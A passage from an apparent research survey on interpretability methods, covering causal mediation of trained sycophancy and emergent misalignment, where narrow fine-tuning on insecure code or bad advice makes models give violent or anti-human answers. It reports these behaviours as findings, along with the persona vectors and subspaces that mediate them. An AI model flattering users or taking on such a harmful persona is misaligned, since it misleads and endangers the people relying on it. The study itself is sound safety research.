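Sometimes the training task does tell researchers what to expect inside a network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on sequences from simple machines with hidden states. The machine prints a symbol at each step and may move to another state, but the network sees only the symbols. The best possible predictor would keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, and Bayes' rule says how it should change when the machine prints a symbol *x*:

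$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the probability that the machine is in state *i*, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in state *i* prints *x* and moves to state *j*. For a simpler example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 90% of the time. After one head, the probability that it is biased rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64.

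When a machine has three hidden states, every belief about them is a point in a triangle. For one of the machines, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal, which the researchers could draw before they examined the network. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the beliefs and recovered the fractal. In another machine, some beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The network's activations also differed between these beliefs, so they carried more information than the network needed to predict the next symbol.

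This is the best evidence that facts about training can predict an internal representation. The prediction depended on having a description of the machine that produced the data and on the network becoming a nearly perfect predictor. Nobody has such a description for Internet text. The linear map is also a kind of probe, so it doesn't show how the network uses the information.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins give a more general reason for optimism in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024). They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and call this the contravariance principle. Two systems that solve a very hard problem are therefore more likely to resemble each other than two that solve an easy one. If so, large language models are likely to differ from one another less than networks trained on toy tasks such as modular addition do.

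A harder task can narrow the choice of mechanisms, as it did in CoinRun. Moving the coin during training made the task harder because going right no longer always worked, and the agents then learned to pursue the coin. But a task narrows the choice only for systems that solve it. The copies of BERT got about 16% of the ordinary test wrong, so they could still be wrong in different ways. A language model's training task is also hard mainly because it covers so many things. A particular behaviour within it, such as agreeing with users, may be easy and have many possible mechanisms.

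In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues describe a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them very accurately without learning the law behind them. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, which should be easy for a system that had learned Newton's law of gravitation. It did badly, and the formulas that best described its answers looked nothing like Newton's. The formulas also differed between samples of solar systems.

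The general method, called an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a model on small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on some underlying state, such as the position on a game board, and tests how the model extends the pattern to new inputs. If the model's information is organised around that state, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and distinguish inputs with different states. Models trained on Othello games tended instead to group boards that allowed the same next moves. Earlier probes had recovered the full board from such a model's activations, so a model can contain information that does not guide how it generalises to a new task.

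The orbit result does not contradict the work on belief states. A predictor needs to track where the planets are and how they are moving, but it does not need to represent the force between them. Astronomers predicted orbits well before Newton described that force. Fine-tuning on a little data also tests what a model learns most readily, so it might miss a law that the model represents in a form the new task does not use. Still, the result is a strong reason not to infer from accurate predictions alone that a model has discovered the law.

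### When the difference matters

Whether underdetermination is a problem depends on what someone wants to know. Within the range that a developer has tested, a network's mechanism usually matters little. The copies of BERT were nearly interchangeable on ordinary sentences, and the modular addition networks all add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy.

Outside that range, a prediction needs either a reason to think that the candidate mechanisms would still produce the same behaviour, or evidence about which one the network has. A behavioural test can provide that evidence, as it did when the researchers moved the coin. If no one thinks of the right test, knowing the mechanism may help. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by trying to predict when a language model's answers would be right.

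In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found internal variables that record how the price compares with each limit. The researchers copied the activations that carry these variables from a new prompt into the model's runs on prompts it was known to answer correctly. If the model then gave the answer it had given to the new prompt, they took this as a sign that it had used the same mechanism on the new prompt and that its answer there was probably right.

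On familiar kinds of prompt, methods based on such variables predicted whether the model's answers were right about as well as the model's own confidence did, or slightly better. The advantage was much larger when the researchers changed the prompts, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method improved on earlier ones by about 14% on a standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, but it works only for tasks whose mechanism researchers have already at least partly identified.

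## What interpretability evidence must show to establish the link

Huang and colleagues predicted correct answers using internal variables that research on finished models had identified without needing to know how training produced them. A claim that a model flatters because users rewarded flattery, and that the reward worked by changing a particular internal representation, requires more, because it describes a chain from the training signal to a mediator (an internal variable through which the training has its effect) and from the mediator to the behaviour.

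### Testing each part of the chain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ratings that favour flattery. The developer suspects that the ratings worked by strengthening one direction in the model's activations, which we can call the approval direction. Researchers have proposed a similar mechanism for "persona directions", which track character traits. Five tests can help assess the developer's suspicion.

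1. Change the signal and see whether the mediator changes. The developer trains two copies of the model that differ only in whether they receive the ratings for flattery, and compares their activity along the approval direction on the same prompts.
2. Change the mediator and see whether the behaviour changes, with the weights and the prompt held fixed.
3. Hold the mediator at its untrained value in the trained model and see whether the effect of training disappears. "Untrained" here means before the stage of training in question, so the comparison is usually with an earlier version of the model and not with random weights.
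4. Repeat the second and third tests on rival mediators, such as other directions that changed just as much during training, and on random directions. These should have much less effect.
5. Use the account to predict a new case. For example, a set of training texts that contains no flattery but strengthens the approval direction should still make the model flatter its users.

A mediator can pass the first two tests even if training did not produce the behaviour mainly through it. The ratings might strengthen the approval direction, and adding activity along that direction might make almost any model flatter people. But this model might flatter mainly because the ratings also weakened its tendency to correct mistakes. The third test would reveal this, because the model would keep flattering after the reset.

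The fourth test needs care because the approval direction may affect the answer through a second variable in a later layer. Resetting that variable would then also remove the flattery, even though the two variables are stages of one path rather than competing explanations.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians measure how much of an effect passes through a mediator with a method called causal mediation analysis. Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the rate of the behaviour when the mediator has the value *m* and the rest of the network is untrained (*t* = 0) or trained (*t* = 1). Let *M*₀ and *M*₁ be the mediator's untrained and trained values. Three effects then have exact definitions:

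$$\text{Total effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

The effects are called "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had on each prompt, rather than one fixed value for all prompts. To measure them, a researcher runs each prompt through both models, copies the mediator's value from one into the other, and averages the results over many prompts. Medical researchers can only estimate such effects, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. Copying is possible with networks, but it makes sense only if the same direction means the same thing in both models. That is plausible when one model is a briefly fine-tuned version of the other, and much less plausible when one of them has random weights.

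The following rates of flattery are invented.

| Rest of the network | Mediator at its untrained value | Mediator at its trained value |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 25% |
| Trained | 10% | 40% |

The total effect of training is 40 − 2 = 38 percentage points. The direct effect, which does not pass through the mediator, is 10 − 2 = 8 points, and the indirect effect is 25 − 2 = 23 points. These add up to only 31. The remaining 7 points are an interaction, which appears only when training has changed both the mediator and the rest of the network:

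$$Y(1,M_1) - Y(1,M_0) - Y(0,M_1) + Y(0,M_0) = 40 - 10 - 25 + 2 = 7$$

Resetting the mediator in the trained model lowers the rate from 40% to 10%. This 30-point drop is the sum of the indirect effect (23 points) and the interaction (7 points).

Interpretability researchers often ask instead whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of the behaviour lost when researchers replace the component's activity with reference values, and sufficiency as the share that remains when they replace everything else. With reference values from the untrained model, the approval direction scores 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 for necessity and 25/40 = 0.63 for sufficiency. Both scores include the 2% of flattery that existed before training. As shares of the total effect, resetting the approval direction removes 30/38, or 79%, and inserting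 it produces 23/38, or 61%.

The two tests give different results because the mediator's effect depends on what else training changed. The reset leaves those other changes in place, so it removes both the mediator's own effect and its interaction with them. The insertion is made in a network without those changes, so the interaction cannot occur. For example, the approval direction might represent that a user wants praise, while a separate change makes the model more likely to act on this.

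At one extreme, the behaviour needs both changes, so resetting the mediator removes the whole effect and inserting it produces none. At the other, either change is enough by itself, so inserting the mediator produces the whole effect and resetting it removes none. A researcher who tried only the reset would then wrongly dismiss the mediator. Researchers therefore have good reason to run both tests and report the interaction.

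### From a causal effect to a mechanism

Numbers like these measure how much depends on a variable but not what the variable does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to propose principles for inferring a mechanism from such results. Their starting principle is that every inference depends on how researchers measure. They point out, for instance, that the results of activation patching can vary with how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the answer.

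The choice of score can change the conclusion, as the invented example shows. Researchers often score patching experiments with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, so they might express the rate of flattery *p* as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale the total effect is 3.49. Resetting the mediator removes 1.79 of it, or 51%, and inserting the mediator produces 2.79, or 80%. The mediator now seems more sufficient than necessary, the reverse of the result in percentage points. The interaction also changes sign, from 7 percentage points to −1.00. Percentage points are the better scale if the question is how often the model will flatter users, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

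The next principle is to treat the proposed form of the mechanism as a hypothesis. The ratings might have produced the behaviour through a direction, a single neuron or a circuit, and Hu and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume the behaviour is organised at whichever level their method gave promising results. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. A researcher who finds a selective unit can therefore check whether the information remains without it, and one who finds a pattern across many units can check whether a few of them are enough.

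Hu and colleagues also distinguish the information a network contains, which a probe can detect, from the information it uses. Scientists can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. A probe that detects "this user wants praise" in a flattering model may show only that the prompt contained this information. An easy and useful check is to test whether the same probe works just as well on the model before it was trained to flatter.

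An intervention can show that a component matters to the behaviour, but Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from the component's causal role. A large effect can also make a component seem more important than it is. When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once because the sudden change disrupts other circuits downstream, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers.

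Ablating a component of a language model can lead researchers to underestimate its role, because other components may take over from it. This self-repair varies from one input to another, so a small drop in performance does not show that the component normally does little.

Even an accurate measurement of the approval direction's effect does not show what the direction does. We would expect resetting it to reduce flattery by 30 points whether it detects that the user wants praise or only makes the wording warmer. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking the model to judge a bad poem. If the direction affects only the wording, resetting it should make the reply cooler but leave the verdict unchanged.

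Components with known roles may still fit together in several ways, so Hu and colleagues treat their organisation as a further question. They describe a study of a brain region that is active in both hemispheres while a mouse prepares to move. Activity recovered quickly when researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, but when they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggested that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers can use the same design on a network by resetting two mediators separately and then together. If each reset alone lowers flattery by 5 points and both together lower it by 35, each mediator compensates when only the other is reset.

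The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider what the explanation should describe. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Five successful tests on one model show how the ratings worked in that model, but to support the general claim that such ratings usually work through an approval direction, researchers have to repeat the training with other random seeds and preferably with other models.

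### Interventions outside the normal range

Steering is the easiest way to change a mediator, but it is easy to add too much. Suppose that activity along the approval direction lies between 0 and 4 on ordinary prompts. A researcher who adds 20 learns what the network does at 20 or more, which may have little to do with why it flatters people when the activity is 3. The mediation tests reduce this risk because they copy values that one of the models produced, but a copied value can still combine with the rest of the network's activity in a way that no prompt would produce.

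A patch can also produce an effect that doesn't occur in the network's normal processing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over this problem, in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate "dormant pathways".

Suppose two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe part of a network's activity. *a* is 1 when the user wants praise and −1 otherwise, but no later computation uses it. Raising *b* would make the model flatter the user, but *b* is 0 on every ordinary prompt. A researcher who does not know this patches along the diagonal direction, in which *a* and *b* increase equally. Copying the diagonal part of the activity from a prompt with *a* = 1 into a run with *a* = −1 adds (1, 1), which changes (*a*, *b*) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then flatters the user because *b* is 1. The network therefore seems to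 represent the user's wish for praise along the diagonal and to use it, even though *a*, which carries this information, has no effect.

In reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that their own method of finding such directions still gives explanations that let people predict and manipulate a model. That is a fair defence if the goal is only to control the model, but it does not support a claim about what training did, since training may never have affected *b*. Patching *a* and *b* separately, or checking whether each varies on real prompts, would expose the mistake.

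### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can find different individual features, although the wider subspaces that the features occupy are more reproducible. One autoencoder might have a single feature for praise, while another might have separate features for praising a user's writing and praising a user's opinions. A claim about the subspace may therefore be safer than a claim that training worked through one feature, which is weak until a second autoencoder finds a similar feature that passes the same tests.

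Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity.

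They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking whether the first input alone is 1 or the second input alone is 1. The researchers tested each candidate location with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 locations that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

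Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This fits the idea that harder tasks narrow the choice of mechanism, but the number of explanations did not come close to one.

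These results give serious reason for caution when a circuit passes a test, although XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

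Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general problem. A researcher who wants to show that a network carries out an algorithm needs a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of a match between a network and an algorithm does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complex as we like, any algorithm matches any network that meets five conditions:

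- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity can produce each output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a map with no limits can in effect be a lookup table that matches each input and intervention to activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

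The same thing happened in practice, even where the last condition did not hold. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They searched language models for an algorithm that identifies the order of the names and picks the person who is not giving. With flexible maps, untrained networks with random weights passed 100% of the interchange tests.

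*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity at each layer. The flexible maps seem to achieve the second kind of match, but only by redefining what the activity means. Requiring the steps to match is therefore right, but it rules out few explanations unless researchers also limit the maps they accept.

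### How much uniqueness the link requires

A claim that links training to behaviour requires a variable that training changed and through which most of the effect passes, but it does not require a unique circuit. If 85 circuits fit a flattering model and all of them run through the approval direction, the developer can say that the flattery depends on that direction without choosing among them. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar response, which is to require only that an explanation let people predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but give identical predictions. The response is less helpful to someone making a debunking claim, because it matters to that claim whether the model has a circuit that assesses a poem's quality before producing praise or one that never does.

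The results on flexible maps also suggest a control for claims about training, which is to fit a map of the same complexity to the untrained network. If that map succeeds too, success after training is not evidence that training produced the mechanism. Two findings by Sutter and colleagues cast further doubt on flexible maps as evidence of what a network has learned. A flexible map failed on names that were not in the examples used to fit it. And as one model learned the task during training, the success of linear maps followed its performance much more closely than the success of flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify a preference for linear maps, and even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

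Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that causal analysis can find something real. They tested predictions about unfamiliar inputs, scoring them from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On familiar questions about prices, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.96, and their method of copying causal variables into other runs scored 0.91. When they changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.63 and their own method only to 0.86. A probe trained on the causal variables themselves scored 0.69. Knowing which variables to examine therefore helped a little, and testing their effect in other runs helped much more.

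Their method was the best on eight of ten such changes. This success would be surprising if the variables were arbitrary, as they can be with a flexible map. The method had little advantage on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. Some variables in early layers also had strong effects on the answer but did not predict well whether it was right, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. A large causal effect is therefore not enough for a good prediction. The study covers only the second half of the chain, because the researchers did not vary the training.

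### A scale for judging studies

The table grades evidence for the claim that a training signal caused a behaviour by changing a particular mediator. The grades are working labels, not an established standard.

| Grade | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | A probe or feature varies with the behaviour, or differs between models with different training. | Whether the signal caused the difference, and whether the model uses the information |
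| 2. One link | A controlled change to the signal changes the mediator, or an intervention on the mediator changes the behaviour. | The other link |
| 3. Both links | The same mediator passes both of these tests. | Whether the training had its effect by this route |
| 4. Mediation | Holding the mediator at its untrained value removes a measured share of the effect of training. | Whether a rival would do as well, and whether the result holds elsewhere |
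| 5. Full chain | The mediator also does much better than rivals and random controls, and the account correctly predicts new cases. | The mediator's exact role, and other models |

Researchers can reach the fourth grade by resetting the mediator after training or by keeping it from changing during training. The second test is somewhat different because the model may learn to flatter in another way, and the flattery will then persist even though the original training produced it through the mediator.

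Studies with the same grade can differ a lot in strength. Removing 79% of an effect is better evidence than removing 10%, and a result is weaker if it depends on one random seed or on steering beyond the normal range. Side effects also weaken a result. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If resetting the approval direction lowers flattery by 30 points and arithmetic accuracy by 10, its specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. If it also lowers spelling and translation accuracy by 30 points each, specificity falls to 0.3, and the reset may be damaging the model generally.

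A low grade does not count against an origin claim, because a controlled experiment can support such a claim without any evidence about a mediator, as with Semmelweis and handwashing. Retraining without the ratings is an experiment of this kind, so it does not appear on the scale. Higher grades matter more for predictions about conditions that nobody can safely test. A debunking claim may need evidence beyond even the fifth grade. A full chain would show that training made the model flatter people through the approval direction, but whether that direction amounts to a wish to please depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

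## Experiments that trace fine-tuning through internal representations to behaviour

Research on emergent misalignment has come closest to testing the whole chain from training signal through internal representation to behaviour. Emergent misalignment can occur when a model is fine-tuned on examples of one narrow fault and then also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave violent and anti-human answers to questions that did not mention code.

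### Why the data do not explain the breadth

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This controlled change to the training signal is good evidence for the origin claim that insecure code offered without an innocent reason caused the misbehaviour.

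The training objective does not explain why the misbehaviour spread beyond code, which is another case of underdetermination. Fine-tuning rewarded the model only for giving high probability to the insecure code. A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise stayed the same could have had the same loss as one that also recommended crimes.

The result also varies between models. Nadaf cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 models with public weights became misaligned consistently across random seeds. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the educational version of the code led to misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the plain version (1.8% to 5.2%). Predictions of broad misalignment based on the dataset alone would often be wrong.

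Nadaf distinguishes two accounts of why narrow fine-tuning has broad effects. On the inference account, the model treats the examples as evidence about who is writing. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, so the model starts to answer other questions as such a person would. On the accumulation account, the broad effects are a by-product of optimisation. The updates strengthen directions that serve the narrow task, and some of these directions also affect unrelated behaviour.

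### Three candidate mediators

In 2025, three teams proposed internal variables that might mediate the effect. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a misaligned version of GPT-4o with the original model. The feature that differed most was a "toxic persona" (Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Increasing this feature's activity induced misalignment, and reducing it suppressed misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned version the team examined.

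Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted the original model's average activations from those of a misaligned fine-tuned model to get a direction at each layer. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers (1 would mean identical directions). Removing one such direction at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only at the layer it came from cut the rate to 4%.

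The two models were certain to differ along this direction, because the team built it from the difference between them. Removing it from models trained on other data also eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This result is stronger because the method did not guarantee it. But all these models were fine-tuned from the same released model, so the result does not show that models with different pretraining share the direction.

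Runjin Chen and colleagues started from a trait. To find a persona vector for evil, for example, they prompted a model to be evil, prompted it again to avoid being evil, and compared the activations. In its simplest form, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{exhibit}} - \bar a_{\text{suppress}}$$

After fine-tuning, researchers can measure how far the model has moved along this vector:

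$$\text{shift} = v \cdot (\bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}})$$

Chen and colleagues found that such shifts predicted how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait. They also estimated the effect of a training example before any training took place, by comparing the example's answer *y* with the answer *y′* that the model would itself have given to the prompt *x*:

$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot [\,a(x,y) - a(x,y')\,]$$

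If the example flatters a user but the model would have replied frankly, the difference along the sycophancy vector should be positive. However, a vector can predict a change in behaviour without mediating it. Undesirable traits also tended to shift together, so a shift along the evil vector might accompany a change that works through another vector. When the team used the vectors to monitor conversations, the correlations came mostly from differences between types of prompt and shrank when the team controlled for prompt type.

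The team's experiments on steering during training are more informative. The team added the unwanted vector *v* to the activations during fine-tuning and stopped adding it when the model was in use. This reduces the pressure on the weights to produce the trait. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple form of fine-tuning can learn to add a constant vector *b* to the activations. If *b* is a multiple of *v*, fine-tuning does exactly what steering does, so the weights have less to learn when a researcher already adds that multiple.

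Steering at one layer did not always stop the model from acquiring the trait. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the vector during training, but this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. A persona vector may therefore mediate much of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning without being the only way the model can acquire the trait.

Beckmann and Butlin think that persona vectors explain why the effects of fine-tuning are so broad, because they act as "gateway features". For example, Dunefsky and Cohan taught a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it then named Hitler as a dinner guest. The model could probably already give such answers, and its position along the evil vector probably determines whether it does, since training on file deletion is very unlikely to have taught it how a villain would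 answer a question about dinner. Steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as we would expect if later layers use the persona representation. These results show that a persona vector can change many behaviours at once, but not that fine-tuning changes them only through persona vectors.

### A subspace chosen before fine-tuning

Wang's feature and Soligo's direction came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a candidate in the original model in three steps.

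1. The model writes an answer under a neutral instruction.
2. It reads that answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction. The words of the answer are identical both times, so the direction reflects what the model has been told about the writer.

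Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept four directions for each field. Each set of four spans a subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random subspaces. The core shared by the four fields' subspaces overlapped by only 0.182 with a similar core for writing style, so style accounts for a small part of it.

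To remove the subspace, Nadaf subtracted from the activations *h* whatever part of them lay within it:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Here the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The main tests used models fine-tuned on bad advice.

| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
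| Remove it only when the fine-tuned model answers | Misalignment falls by 36% | Misalignment rises by 1.6% with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Stop the weight updates from writing along it | 26.6% misaligned answers | 26.7% with no restriction |

The first row is the strongest evidence so far that emergent misalignment needs an internal representation to form. However, the model also stopped giving bad advice on the topic it was trained on (that measure fell from 0.902 to 0), so there was no narrow misbehaviour left to generalise. Nadaf accepts that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. The subspace also overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant persona, but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still reduced misaligned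 answers to 0.0%.

Drake and Eberstadt, whose results Nadaf reviews, provide some evidence that the narrow skill and the broad misalignment can be separated. When they removed a persona direction throughout a fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction gave a rate of 4.4%. These rates are low, so the result is less striking than Nadaf's, but it avoids the main problem.

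The second row of the table suggests that the finished model's misalignment does not depend on the subspace alone. Removing the subspace after training left about two thirds of the misalignment. That remainder may arise through other routes, or the intervention may have been too weak. The third row shows that the subspace can produce misalignment, but the largest dose produced more than fine-tuning did. To measure the indirect effect of training, Nadaf would have to add the amount that training added on each prompt.

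The result also depends on how researchers intervene. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misaligned answers from about 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimiser compensated for activity along it being pushed below zero. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that adding an unwanted vector can prevent a trait. However, Drake and Eberstadt had only one run of each kind.

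Nadaf argues that the results as a whole favour the inference account, but some of the evidence is weak. In 69% of prompt groups, the first training update on plain insecure code increased the likelihood of misaligned answers more than the first update on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and an update on harmless conversation pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than the insecure-code update did.

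The inference account also predicts that a fixed amount of bad data will do more harm when it covers more fields, because it is then stronger evidence of a bad character. One measure based on the probabilities of prepared answers supported this. When a judge model rated freely written answers, the rate was 26.9% for four fields and averaged 15.4% for one. That difference was not statistically reliable, and one mixture of two fields reached 41.0%. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that a persona structure exists before fine-tuning than to the claim that the model infers who wrote the data.

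### Which training examples matter

Training-data attribution approaches the problem from the data. Retraining without each example in turn would take one training run per example, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

$$I(z) = -\nabla \phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

*I*(*z*) is the estimated effect of giving example *z* slightly more weight in training, φ is a measure of the behaviour, and *L* is the loss on *z*. *H* describes how the slope of the overall training loss changes as the model's weights change, which determines how far one example can shift them.

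Suppose a network has one weight. For small increases in that weight, flattery rises at a rate of 3 and the loss on one example falls at a rate of 2. If *H* is 4, the example's influence on flattery is −3 × (−2) ÷ 4 = 1.5. The influence is positive because more training on the example would raise the weight, which would increase flattery. The calculation uses the network's weights but does not identify any representation or circuit.

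*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested such rankings on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, each half faulty and half harmless. The researchers removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and had a judge model score how evil the answers were. Removal consistently lowered the score, and training only on the highest-ranked examples raised it. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on a selected part of it gave a score about ten times as high. These results strongly support origin claims about those examples because the researchers retrained the models rather than relying on the estimates alone.

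Their new method changes what the influence function measures. The usual φ is the loss on a particular answer, so the ranking may favour examples that merely share words with it. Concept Influence uses activity along a chosen direction, such as a persona vector:

$$\phi(\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

Here, *a*ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ on a test prompt *x*. For a model's answer about taking revenge, standard influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief, which resembled incidental details of the answer, while Concept Influence picked out examples about oppression and crime. Concept Influence also did better than standard influence functions when Kowal and colleagues removed examples and retrained the model.

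The formula becomes approximately the projection difference of Chen and colleagues if we also ignore *H* and how changing the weights for one prompt affects activity on another. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. An even simpler filter, which uses only the activity of the training example along the vector, took 57 seconds but sometimes failed entirely on mathematics problems with mistakes in them, which contain little that looks evil before training.

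The filter worked well on a dataset of conversations written by people. Training on the 5% of the data it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset (67), and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. A developer could use this result without knowing how the network produces harmful answers. But the result does not show that the data affected behaviour through the persona vector, since an example can activate the vector and still cause harmful behaviour through a different mechanism.

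### From features back to pretraining text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, combined attribution with interventions on features. They trained four models on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison models on good advice in the same fields. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did. This comparison is better than one with the original model because it cancels out changes from learning about medicine or law in general.

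They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active after training on bad advice, selected those that seemed relevant, and steered the well-behaved models with them. About 20% of the selected features induced misalignment. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which normally activates on attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. In three of the models, they also tested random features from among those that had changed most, and these almost never induced misalignment.

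How much a feature changed during training did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. A feature may change a lot because training altered the format of the answers, for instance. The features that induced the most misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress when repairing a misaligned model. In Llama 3.1, training had weakened a feature for the assistant's identity, and strengthening it reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Training may therefore cause misalignment partly by weakening the usual persona, as well as by strengthening a bad one.

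Vetter and colleagues next looked for the source of the harmful features. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most and found many about villains, domination and manipulation, along with sarcastic writing on various topics. They call this attribution correlational because a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. The models' actual pretraining data are also not public.

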